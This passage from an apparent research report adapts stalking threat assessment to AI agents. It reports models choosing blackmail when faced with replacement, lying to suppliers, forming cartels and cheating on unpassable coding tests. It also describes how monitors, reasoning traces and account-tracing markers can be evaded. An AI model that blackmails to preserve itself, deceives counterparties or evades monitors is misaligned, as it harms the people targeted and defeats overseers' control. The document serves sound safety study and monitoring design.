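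The misconduct that Andon Labs describes in newer models is much calmer. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. The improvement didn't last. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring customers' complaints.

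A monitor that looked for capital letters and shrinking deadlines would have caught Haiku but missed the newer models' behavior. Their false statements can at least be checked. If an agent tells a supplier that it has a lower quote and its log contains no such quote, the monitor can detect the lie before the email is sent. Lying in a negotiation is quite different from persecuting the supplier, but it suggests that more capable agents may harm people without appearing to lose their temper.

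### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in a scenario that Anthropic published under the name "agentic misalignment". *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which reran the test on smaller models, summarises the design. An agent called Alex reads a fictional company's email and learns that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it at 5 pm that day and is having an affair. Alex's task of serving American interests also conflicts with the company's shift to a global strategy. The agent can argue its case, accept the decision or use the affair against Johnson.

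A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, extended the test to 22 models, with 100 runs for each condition.

| Model | Blackmail in the 2025 study | Blackmail in the replications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 95% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 28% |
| Ministral 8B | – | 18% |
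| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0% |

The first replication also tested each pressure separately. With only the conflict of goals, none of the three models tested blackmailed anyone. With only the threat of replacement, Gemma did so in 1% of runs and the other two never did. These small models almost always needed both pressures to resort to blackmail, but a larger model in the sequel, DeepSeek Chat, did not. It blackmailed in 72% of ordinary runs and still did so in 24% when it faced replacement without any conflict of goals.

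Instructions strongly affected some models. Three lines telling the agent that all strategies were acceptable, including using personal information, raised Ministral's rate from 18% to 68%. An instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10% but did not change DeepSeek Chat's. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, telling three frontier models the probability of an audit reduced harmful behaviour by 18 to 49 percentage points, so mentioning a monitor in the agent's instructions may itself prevent some harm.

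It is unclear how much the zeros show. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes them to better training. Training a model on examples of good conduct in situations very like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but including ethical reasoning in the examples reduced it to 3%. Examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked equally well, which suggests that the models aren't just memorising the test. However, models often recognise that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs. Anthropic withheld its full results on such scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often noticed that they were artificial, according to company documentation quoted by Willison.

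Both explanations are probably partly right. Models that pass this test can still mistreat people elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI exercise. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that blackmail in the original scenario has declined, but cites the matplotlib attack as a real-world warning of the same kind of behaviour.

### One email and no build-up

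These experiments are a problem for any method that relies on a gradual build-up of warning signs. The agent reads its mail, reasons for a few paragraphs and sends one message. Before that, it has not contacted Johnson repeatedly, ignored a refusal from him or shown a burst of activity, so the counts from the previous sections would all be at or near zero when the threat arrived.

There is a sequence within the response, but its most obvious early step, mentioning the affair as leverage, is useless as a warning sign. In the first replication, Ministral's reasoning mentioned it in all 18 runs that ended in blackmail and in 81 of the 82 that did not. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* proposes such mentions as an early warning that a model is close to misbehaving, but they don't reliably show this either, because Claude models recognised the opportunity in every run and never took it. Understanding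 the email includes noticing that the secret could hurt someone, as a careful human assistant would.

Two other checks look more promising because neither requires a history. The first is to watch for events that could trigger the behaviour. Human last-resort behaviour often follows an event such as the loss of a job or a partner, and in these experiments the equivalent is an email from the operator's staff. An operator that is about to replace or overrule an agent therefore knows when the risk rises. It can restrict the agent's outgoing messages for those hours, or deny it access to private correspondence from the start.

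A monitor can also check the message itself and hold it if the agent mentions private information about someone that its task gave it no reason to raise. This check has to cover hints. In one run from the sequel, Gemma impersonated another employee and wrote an email that named Johnson's wife and alluded to the affair without stating a threat. A keyword filter might miss that email, although GPT-4o, which classified the responses, labelled it as blackmail.

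Methods that rely on counting, including those for fixation and repeated contact, miss a single coercive act. Monitoring can still work if the monitor is able to read and stop messages. However, it has to judge one email without the evidence that a long pursuit would have provided, and it will sometimes hold a message from an agent that is properly reporting misconduct.

### Written reasoning as leakage

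People who plan attacks often tell someone. In a US study of prevented school attacks, cited in Ahlig and colleagues' survey of earlier research, 94% of the students had communicated something about their plans. In the 11 German attacks, the first leak came between 70 and 2,080 days beforehand. Bystanders usually didn't take such remarks seriously. An earlier study of the same attacks found that schools had noticed the attacker's behaviour in every case but responded appropriately in only two.

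Agents sometimes leak their intentions in this ordinary sense, as when Haiku told its sub-agent about the campaign it was planning against Everett. But an agent's written reasoning is closer to a diary. Ahlig and colleagues excluded diaries because nobody had read them before the attack, so they couldn't have helped prevent it. An operator, however, can read an agent's reasoning while the agent is writing it. In the AISI exercise, the Mythos agent's plan to make a second account look independent appeared in its reasoning before the account posted anything. Notes in a memory file can reveal a plan in the same way.

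The value of this depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produces the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on the blackmail scenario with four open reasoning models. They took 20 pieces of reasoning per model that had ended in blackmail, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the rest again 100 times. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few lines later, so they kept deleting it until it no longer returned. They then used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much the deletion changed the distribution of outcomes, which ranged from open blackmail to acceptance.

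Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that survival comes before ethics, produced almost no shift (between 0.001 and 0.003). They were also the easiest to remove, and stopped reappearing after one to four deletions. Sentences that set out a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle and make it clear that his affair would come out, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably rationalisations. An agent's stated plans are therefore better evidence for a monitor than its stated reasons.

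A model's reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They took cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had therefore influenced many small steps in the reasoning, with no single sentence that a reader could object to. Earlier work they cite on job applications found that a candidate's ethnicity or gender can affect a model's decision, yet its reasoning virtually never mentions either. An agent could likewise treat one person worse than others for a reason that appears nowhere in its log.

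An agent's conduct is also hard to improve by editing its reasoning. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate barely changed, because the models tended to ignore or override them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself worked far better and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An operator who deletes a hostile thought by hand and sees no change in behavior therefore can't conclude that the thought was harmless.

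Some operators can't read a model's reasoning at all. A commenter on the 22-model study points out that OpenAI's developer interface doesn't show it for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so operators using those models can look for leaked intentions only in messages, notes and tool calls.

The evidence supports having the monitor hold an agent's next message if the agent writes down a plan to expose someone, since an explicit plan is informative even if the stated motive is not. The absence of such a plan from the agent's reasoning reveals little, so the monitor should still check the message.

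### Last-resort statements and the desperation finding

Under Deisinger's definition of last resort, the person must also regard the consequences of violence as justified. Agents readily express despair without going that far. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed and begged for something to do, writing "Just save me from this existential dread!" It threatened nobody, and later it noticed that its goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. A monitor that treated despair as a warning sign would have raised a false alarm. A statement of despair should count only if it comes with a plan directed at a person.

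It may be better to look for warning signs in a model's internal activity than in its words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in the model's activity for each emotion word, such as "desperate". Researchers can measure how strongly that direction is present at each word, or steer the model by adding more of it while the model works.

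They then applied this to the blackmail scenario, in a version where the model blackmailed in 22% of runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the desperate pattern rose sharply while the model weighed its options and chose blackmail, then fell back once it returned to routine email. Strengthening this pattern raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. With calm reduced, one response included the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." A moderate amount of anger also raised the blackmail rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

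An independent test on another model partly supports this. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* used Gemma 3 12B and a single scale from calm to desperate. Blackmail fell from 67% to 13% with added calm and rose to 80% with added desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the rise amounts to two or three runs and could easily be chance. The fall is much larger. At twice the strength, calm eliminated blackmail and 73% of responses still made sense, but random changes of the same size turned every response into gibberish. The author is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real but only about 50% confident in the emotional interpretation.

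Neither study shows that a model feels desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including a fictional character's. This limits the comparison with a man whose desperation builds over months. The blackmail result comes from an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released one rarely behaves this way. Steering shows that adding a pattern can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the pattern caused the blackmail in runs without steering.

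The finding can be reconciled with that of Macar and colleagues, who found that statements about survival hardly mattered. They deleted sentences, while Sofroniew and colleagues changed the activity that helps produce them, and that activity can influence the decision even if the sentences don't. The two teams also studied different models.

Anthropic's coding experiments pose the biggest problem for a monitor that reads text. The model had to pass tests it could not pass without cheating, and the desperate pattern grew stronger as its attempts failed. When researchers strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more often, but in some of those runs its written reasoning remained methodical and calm. If the same can happen when the obstacle is a person, an agent could reach the point that assessors call last resort without writing anything that sounds desperate.

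## Whose conduct is it? Operators, copies and memory

Threat assessors can add to a person's file over several months because the person stays the same. An agent is a combination of a model, saved files, accounts and an operator, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. Before a monitor can count contacts or date a change in behaviour, someone has to decide which contacts and behaviour to attribute to the same agent.

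### Deleting an agent and copying it

Suppose the history society becomes uneasy about its agent on Tuesday, deletes it and sets up a new one on Wednesday. To save time, somebody copies the old memory file across. The new agent has never written to the photographer and its log is empty, but it soon reads the note that she is delaying the leaflet and that it should find another way to reach her. An assessor who treated each installation as a new subject would have closed the case, even though she is in the same position as on Tuesday.

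If the society had wiped the memory file instead, it would have deleted the note, but also the record of her refusal. Given the same errand, the next run would probably have found her address and asked her again. The operator therefore needs to store refusals where a reset won't erase them and load them into every later run.

Suppose the society runs ten copies of the agent and each sends the photographer one polite email. No log contains more than one message, but she receives ten. This is a single campaign, even if nobody intended it, because one society started all ten copies. If the emails came instead from ten unrelated societies that happened to want the same picture, they would still be a nuisance, but nobody would be pursuing her. The emails could be identical in both cases, especially if all the agents use the same model. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor has to look for a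 common source, such as an operator, an instruction or a shared file.

| Possible unit | Agent deleted, memory file kept | Ten copies write once each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A new case | Ten harmless cases | Loses the history at every restart |
| Memory file | The same case | One case if the copies share the file | Anyone with access can edit or copy it |
| Model | The same case | One case, even if the operators are strangers | Covers everyone else who uses the model |
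| Account | The same case if the new agent uses the old account | One case if the copies share an account | One operator can have many, and people steal them |
| Operator | The same case | One case if one operator runs them all | Often unknown |

The operator is the closest equivalent to the person assessed in a stalking case, but a monitor may not know who the operator is, and one operator may run fifty agents on unrelated tasks. It seems better to open a file on each pursuit, meaning one target and every run that concerns that target and shares an operator, an account or a memory file with the others. In the AISI exercise, some agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and those accounts would have linked the runs. An account used by a whole department would also link unrelated runs, but requiring each run to concern the same target keeps most of the department's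 work out of the file.

The file should record which model each agent runs on as background, because the model affects how likely an agent is to persist or retaliate. But a shared model can't establish that two agents are part of the same pursuit.

### Detecting changes in an agent's files

Since saved files can carry a pursuit from one run to the next, a monitor should also watch for edits to them. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, describe a way to score such edits automatically. They tested it on one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. The method has four steps:

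1. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts the file before and after the edit into two lists of 4,096 numbers. The program scales each list, treated as a vector, to length 1.
2. It subtracts the first vector from the second and scales the difference to length 1. The result, *d*, represents the direction of the change.
3. A regression on labelled examples finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the labels. These run from −1, for an edit that makes the agent much more careful with data, to +1, for one that makes it much more intrusive.
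4. The score of a new edit is *d·w + b*.

The examples came from 63 public skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of task. The researchers altered these files to make 68 pairs of original and altered versions, and scored each pair with weights fitted to the other 67. The method got the direction right in 62 pairs (91.2%), and its six errors all had scores close to zero. A set of pattern-matching rules was right for 63.2% of pairs. GPT-5.4, which read the edits and classified them, got all 68 right.

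These figures don't show how many false alarms the method would raise in use. Every edit in the test clearly changed the trait in one direction or the other, whereas most edits to a working agent's files are routine, such as a corrected address or a new reminder. Step 2 also discards the size of the change, so a one-line edit could score as high as a complete rewrite. When Leshin and colleagues tried the method on their own engineering assistant, the largest score came after remote-login functions were added to a skill file. That change is sensible to flag, but it is only one example. They acknowledge that the system can't deal with an adversary who hides files or submits fake ones.

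To detect a growing pursuit, the method would need to measure a different trait, perhaps readiness to retaliate against people who refuse something. It would also have to work on memory and personality files, which they didn't test. Those files are usually short, so an operator could probably afford to have a strong model read every edit, which was also the more accurate option. The fixed score, however, gives the same result each time, which helps when comparing edits made months apart. Even a dated version history would help by showing when a line such as the matplotlib agent's "Don't stand down" entered the file.

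### When the fixated party is human

In other cases the operator is the pursuer and uses the AI as a tool. Two recent American prosecutions ended in guilty pleas, though only one established what the AI did.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), James Florence, a computer specialist from Massachusetts, admitted pursuing one woman from 2014 to 2024. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he used her name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots that impersonated her. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" He also posted her details on at least 15 websites. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts,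 2025). He had targeted more than a dozen women since 2008, so most of his conduct came before the chatbots. They automated impersonation he had already done by hand, such as a 2017 advertisement he posted in the same woman's name in Craigslist's section for casual sex.

Brett Dadig, from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. He harassed 11 women in person, by phone and on his podcast, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, in *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). It also reports that he breached protection orders two of the women had obtained, and that when gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city. He was sentenced to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced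 to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

The chatbot's part in Dadig's case is less certain. According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, prosecutors alleged that he used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to keep making the podcast and to visit more gyms to find women. But Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that the claim of encouragement came from Dadig himself. Dadig, who harassed 11 women, has an obvious reason to shift some of the blame. His plea establishes the harassment, but not what the chatbot wrote or whether he would have stopped without it.

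A lawsuit against OpenAI makes a stronger claim about a chatbot's influence, which no court has yet upheld. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued the company over her former partner's conduct. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) alleges that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reinforced his delusions and produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent this kind of material to her family, friends and managers. She also alleges that an automated system closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and that staff restored it the next day. According to her, OpenAI took no action after she reported him in November.

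Doe has no direct access to his chat logs. According to a footnote in the complaint, her lawyers relied on documents he sent her, emails he copied to her and his own descriptions of his chats. Doe faults OpenAI for restoring an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but her evidence for that title is a screenshot from about four weeks after the account was restored. The conversation may not have existed when staff reviewed the account, which also weakens her argument.

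On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A temporary order like this protects the person making the allegations while the case proceeds, and isn't a finding that the allegations are true.

The chat logs could help settle the main dispute, which is how much the chatbot added to a fixation that may have existed anyway. If the man called her an abuser first and the chatbot tidied up his prose, it helped him harass her but didn't supply the grievance. It contributed much more if he was puzzled about a break-up and the chatbot introduced the idea that she was manipulating him, which is close to what the complaint alleges.

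### What the log of a human pursuer's agent looks like

The log below is invented. A man is using an agent to pursue a woman who has left him.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 23:10 | Instruction: "Find out which gym she goes to now." |
| 23:14 | The agent searches for her and reports the name of a gym |
| 23:20 | Instruction: "She's blocked me. Write to her as if you were the gym." |
| 23:21 | The agent emails her about her membership |
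| Tuesday 03:05 | Instruction: "Check every ten minutes whether she's answered." |
| 03:15 to 07:45 | The agent checks the inbox 28 times |
| 07:50 | Instruction: "She'll be sorry she ignored me." |

Like the debt collector's agent, this one would not register as fixated, because it only followed instructions and wrote nothing hostile. The warning signs are in the man's messages: the research, the attempt to get around a block, the attention in the middle of the night and the veiled threat. The agent still sent a deceptive email to someone who had refused contact, and a monitor should stop such an email regardless of whose idea it was. But replacing the agent would do little to protect the woman, because the man could give the same instructions to the next one.

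To work out whose pursuit it is, a monitor can record who introduced each new step. In the history society's log, the operator gave one harmless instruction and the agent was the first to bring up the manager. Here the man supplied the target, the pretext and the threat. In many real logs, the person and the agent will both introduce steps, for instance when a user complains about a colleague and the agent suggests looking into the colleague's past.

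The logs of Florence's chatbots would show strangers asking questions but no messages to the victim, so a count of contacts with her would stay at zero. The evidence would be in the chatbots' setup, where somebody had entered a real woman's address and an invitation to visit.

Once the signs point to the operator, the usual risk factors in threat assessment apply. Assessors would want to know whether he has been violent before, used to live with the target, has weapons or has breached a court order, as Dadig did. A log may not contain any of this, and the company running the monitor can't look it up in police records.

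The case of Darren Zhou in Florida shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the authorities in May 2026 to messages Zhou had sent ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. Over roughly two months, he had written about weapons he said he had bought and about tracking her movements. Detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages she had received and kept, and found details specific to him. In August he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and a related communications offence, and received eight years' probation. His messages to ChatGPT would count as pathway behaviour and leakage under the original human definitions.

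### Risk factors that do not transfer, and new ones

When the conduct comes from the agent, most of the personal history that assessors collect has no equivalent. Mental disorder is the clearest example, so psychiatric care, on which the British Centre often relies, is not an option. An operator can edit the agent's files instead.

Criminal history is only partly useful as a warning sign for agents. A conviction for assault remains informative about a person for years, but an operator may learn little from an agent's past incidents once a new version of the model replaces the old one. However, all installations of a model share some history, so if one agent harasses a reviewer, that is evidence about other agents with the same model and similar files, including those with clean records.

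Assessors worry about social decline partly because a man who has lost his job and his marriage has less to lose. An agent never had either, so it starts without those restraints, and a court can't imprison it. Mentioning an audit changed models' conduct in the deterrence experiments, but that doesn't mean the models feared anything. Operators can fear fines and prison, so it makes more sense to aim penalties at them.

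Other risk factors are new. An operator can install a hostile personality file on a thousand agents in an afternoon. Because agents can work without sleep, activity at 3 a.m. is a sign of agitation only if a human is giving the instructions, and a quarrel has no natural pause in which it might cool. Anyone with access to an agent's files can rewrite its character between one message and the next.

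Switching between models, as the matplotlib operator did, makes baselines unreliable because one model may look people up more often than another, so the log should record which model produced each step.

### Do the stalker types help?

In 1999, Mullen and colleagues classified stalkers into five types, based mainly on their motive and their earlier relationship with the victim. The types are useful because motive affects how a stalker responds to intervention. A clumsy suitor may give up after a firm warning, while someone who believes the victim secretly loves him may treat a court order as a test of his devotion.

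| Type | What the person wants | What tends to help | Nearest case involving an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Reconciliation with a former partner, or revenge | Legal sanctions and help in accepting the loss | None |
| Resentful | Vindication for a perceived wrong | Early attention to the complaint, then sanctions | The matplotlib agent |
| Intimacy seeker | Love from somebody who has offered none | Psychiatric treatment | Bing's chatbot with Kevin Roose |
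| Incompetent suitor | A date | A clear warning and help with social skills | An agent that keeps sending invitations because it never registers the refusal |
| Predatory | Sexual gratification and control, often in preparation for an assault | Custody and treatment for sexual offending | None |

The last column lists resemblances in wording and conduct, but an operator can't tell from them what to do. Calling the matplotlib agent resentful suggests that somebody should address its complaint, but that would leave its personality file unchanged. The remedies in the third column work on a person's beliefs, relationships or fear of consequences, whereas an operator fixes an agent by changing an instruction, a note, a file, a model or its access to tools. Two agents that both look resentful may need different repairs, so classifying agents by the source of their conduct is more useful than classifying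 them by apparent motive.

The types are still useful when the operator is the pursuer. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* quotes Zhou as writing, "If I can't have her, no one can." That closely fits the rejected type, and an assessor would learn much more from it about Zhou than about ChatGPT.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

None of this helps if nobody can find the operator. Someone receiving an agent's messages can't see which account is behind them, and the company hosting the model, which can see the account, doesn't know what the agent does elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?*, which first appeared in May 2026, proposes using planted markers to link an agent's conduct to an account. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks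 the company to search its logs from around that time for a session that received the same content.

The simplest marker is a unique string, such as a reference code in a reply to the agent. In the experiments, a search found every code planted in a conversation. But an operator who wants to hide can have software paraphrase incoming text, which destroys the code. The researchers also used combinations of ordinary properties, such as the topic and tone of a message, which survive rewording. They picked several properties at random from a longer list and counted a session as a match if a classifier found enough of them.

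With five properties and a threshold of three, the method recovered 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a search window with 100,000 active conversations would produce about 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting, with nine properties and a threshold of six, would cut that to about 200 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. The output is a list for investigators to review, and suspending every account on it would be reckless.

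Evasion can also work. Simple rephrasing reduced recovery at the first setting from 96.4% to 83.1%, and an operator who knew the full list of properties and rewrote every one it found reduced it to 19.2%. Such rewriting also damages the information the agent works from. In a test with nine properties, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and the method still recovered about 85%.

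The method suits repeated pursuit better than a single attack, because investigators can plant a marker where the agent keeps returning, whereas a one-off attacker may never come back to read it. But any long enough passage can be a marker if it appears in only one session during the window, so the target's own earlier reply might work, provided the company still has the logs and other agents weren't reading the same page.

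Investigators can't trace models that people run on their own computers this way, because no company logs their activity. If an operator switches between providers, investigators have to ask the one the agent was using when it read the marker, or ask them all. Even a correct match identifies only an account. The owner of the account behind the Fedora bug reports said that someone had stolen his credentials, and investigators would have to check that kind of claim before blaming anyone.

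### Who is legally responsible?

American courts have only begun to decide who counts as acting when an AI agent does something. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how that law applies to agents.

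In the court's view, the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court reasoned that only a person can access a computer in the sense of the Act, and that here the person was the user, who instructed the assistant and ran it on their own computer. Perplexity therefore probably hadn't accessed Amazon's servers, and the court lifted the preliminary injunction against it. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

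The decision covers only access under one Act, on the facts before the court. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

The federal stalking statute also refers to "whoever" commits the acts it lists, so a court that followed the same reasoning would look for a human or corporate defendant. Finding one is easy when a man like Florence builds the chatbot himself. But the statute requires an intent to harass or do something worse, so finding a defendant is much harder when an operator denies ordering or even reading the attack, as in the matplotlib case. At the hearing in the Amazon case, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. If neither the agent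 nor the operator had intent, the stalking statute may not apply to anyone.

Negligence is a more promising basis for a claim against a careless operator, because it requires a failure to take reasonable care but not a wish to harm. It could also reach the company that supplies the model. Doe's lawsuit against OpenAI includes negligence claims and claims that treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, suggests that a provider may become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to facilitate its users' activities, but that nobody yet knows how much is enough.

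## How well do the signs predict harm?

Tracing an agent to its operator is useful only if the agent's conduct was a warning of harm. Evidence on whether such conduct predicts harm is limited even for people. Most of it compares people who have attacked someone with people who haven't, and a sign can separate those two groups well without being much help in predicting who will attack.

### Reliability, discrimination and prediction

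A sign is reliable if people who independently read the same record agree on whether it is present. Simple agreement is misleading when a sign is rare. Suppose two readers search 100 agent logs for grievance narratives. Each finds ten, but only five are the same ones. They agree on 90 of the 100 logs, but two people who each picked ten logs at random would agree on 82 on average. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the readers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

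A warning sign helps predict harm if it is more common in harmful cases than in harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that show the sign, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that show it. Sensitivity divided by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which the odds of harm are multiplied when the sign is present. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If one case in five ends in harm, the odds are 1 to 4, and a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 1 to 1.

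It is hardest to show that the signs predict later harm. Researchers have to record the signs before any harm occurs and then follow everyone, including the people who look harmless. For an outcome as rare as an attack, that could mean following thousands of people for years to observe a handful of cases. Assessors also have to intervene if they see someone preparing an attack, and when they prevent it, their correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

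### A survey of people who had made threats

In February 2026, Almond and colleagues published a survey with counts for all eight signs. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, to recruit adults in the United States or Canada who had threatened violence against a person, group or organisation between 2015 and 2020. They excluded anyone whose threat came moments before the violence, as when a robber threatens a victim. For $7.50, each participant answered one question about each sign and reported whether they had committed or attempted violence after the threat. Violence included anything from pushing or spitting to homicide. Of the 257 people in the final sample, 133 had been violent.

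| Sign | Violent (of 133) | Not violent (of 124) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) | 4.1 |
| Identification | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) | 3.8 |
| Pathway | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) | 1.1 |

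The percentages here are calculated from the counts because Almond and colleagues divided most of theirs by the whole sample instead of by the group. For example, they print 35% for pathway behaviour among violent participants, but the correct figure is 68%. The counts match the reported average of 5.3 signs per violent participant, while the printed percentages would give about three.

Fixation was the second weakest of the eight signs. Violent participants reported it about as often as they reported most other signs, but 31% of peaceful participants also reported it, a much higher rate than for any other sign except a direct threat. The wording probably explains part of this, because the question asked whether participants had been strongly interested in the target and often occupied with thoughts of them. That must be true of many people who are angry enough to threaten someone but never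 go further. The differences among the top six signs could easily be chance. The 95% range for leakage runs from about 2.8 to 7.0, while the range for fixation is about 1.6 to 2.9.

The result for direct threats isn't a fair test, because everyone in the sample had made a threat of some kind. In a sample of ordinary people, a direct threat might be much more informative.

Almond and colleagues also ran a stepwise regression, which starts with no signs and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction, given those already included. It stopped after adding pathway, energy burst and novel aggression, with odds ratios of 3.95, 3.49 and 2.91. Each odds ratio compares the odds of violence with and without that sign, holding the other two constant, so these figures aren't comparable with the likelihood ratios in the table. They are also imprecise, with a 95% range for novel aggression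 of 1.32 to 6.41. Leakage was not added despite its high likelihood ratio, probably because people who leaked their intentions tended to show the other signs as well. Of the five signs left out, fixation would have improved the prediction least, even less than direct threats.

### Signs that overlap

The regression also shows that an assessor could easily count the same evidence twice. Considered separately, pathway, energy burst and novel aggression each have an odds ratio of about 9. The regression estimates that someone who showed all three would have about 40 times the odds of violence of someone who showed none. If the three signs were independent, the figure would be nearly 800.

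An agent's warning signs will probably overlap in the same way. If an agent decides to pressure a reviewer through his employer, that one decision may produce a web search, a note about the plan and a burst of emails. A monitor that counts these as three separate warnings will overestimate the danger.

The number of signs still mattered in the survey, where violent participants reported 5.3 on average and peaceful ones about two. But a rule that flags anyone with at least one sign, like the one at Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, would have barely separated the two groups. It would have flagged at least the 73% of peaceful participants who had made a direct threat, so its likelihood ratio couldn't have been higher than about 1.4. The rule may work better at the Centre, which doesn't deal only with people who have made threats.

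### How far to trust the survey

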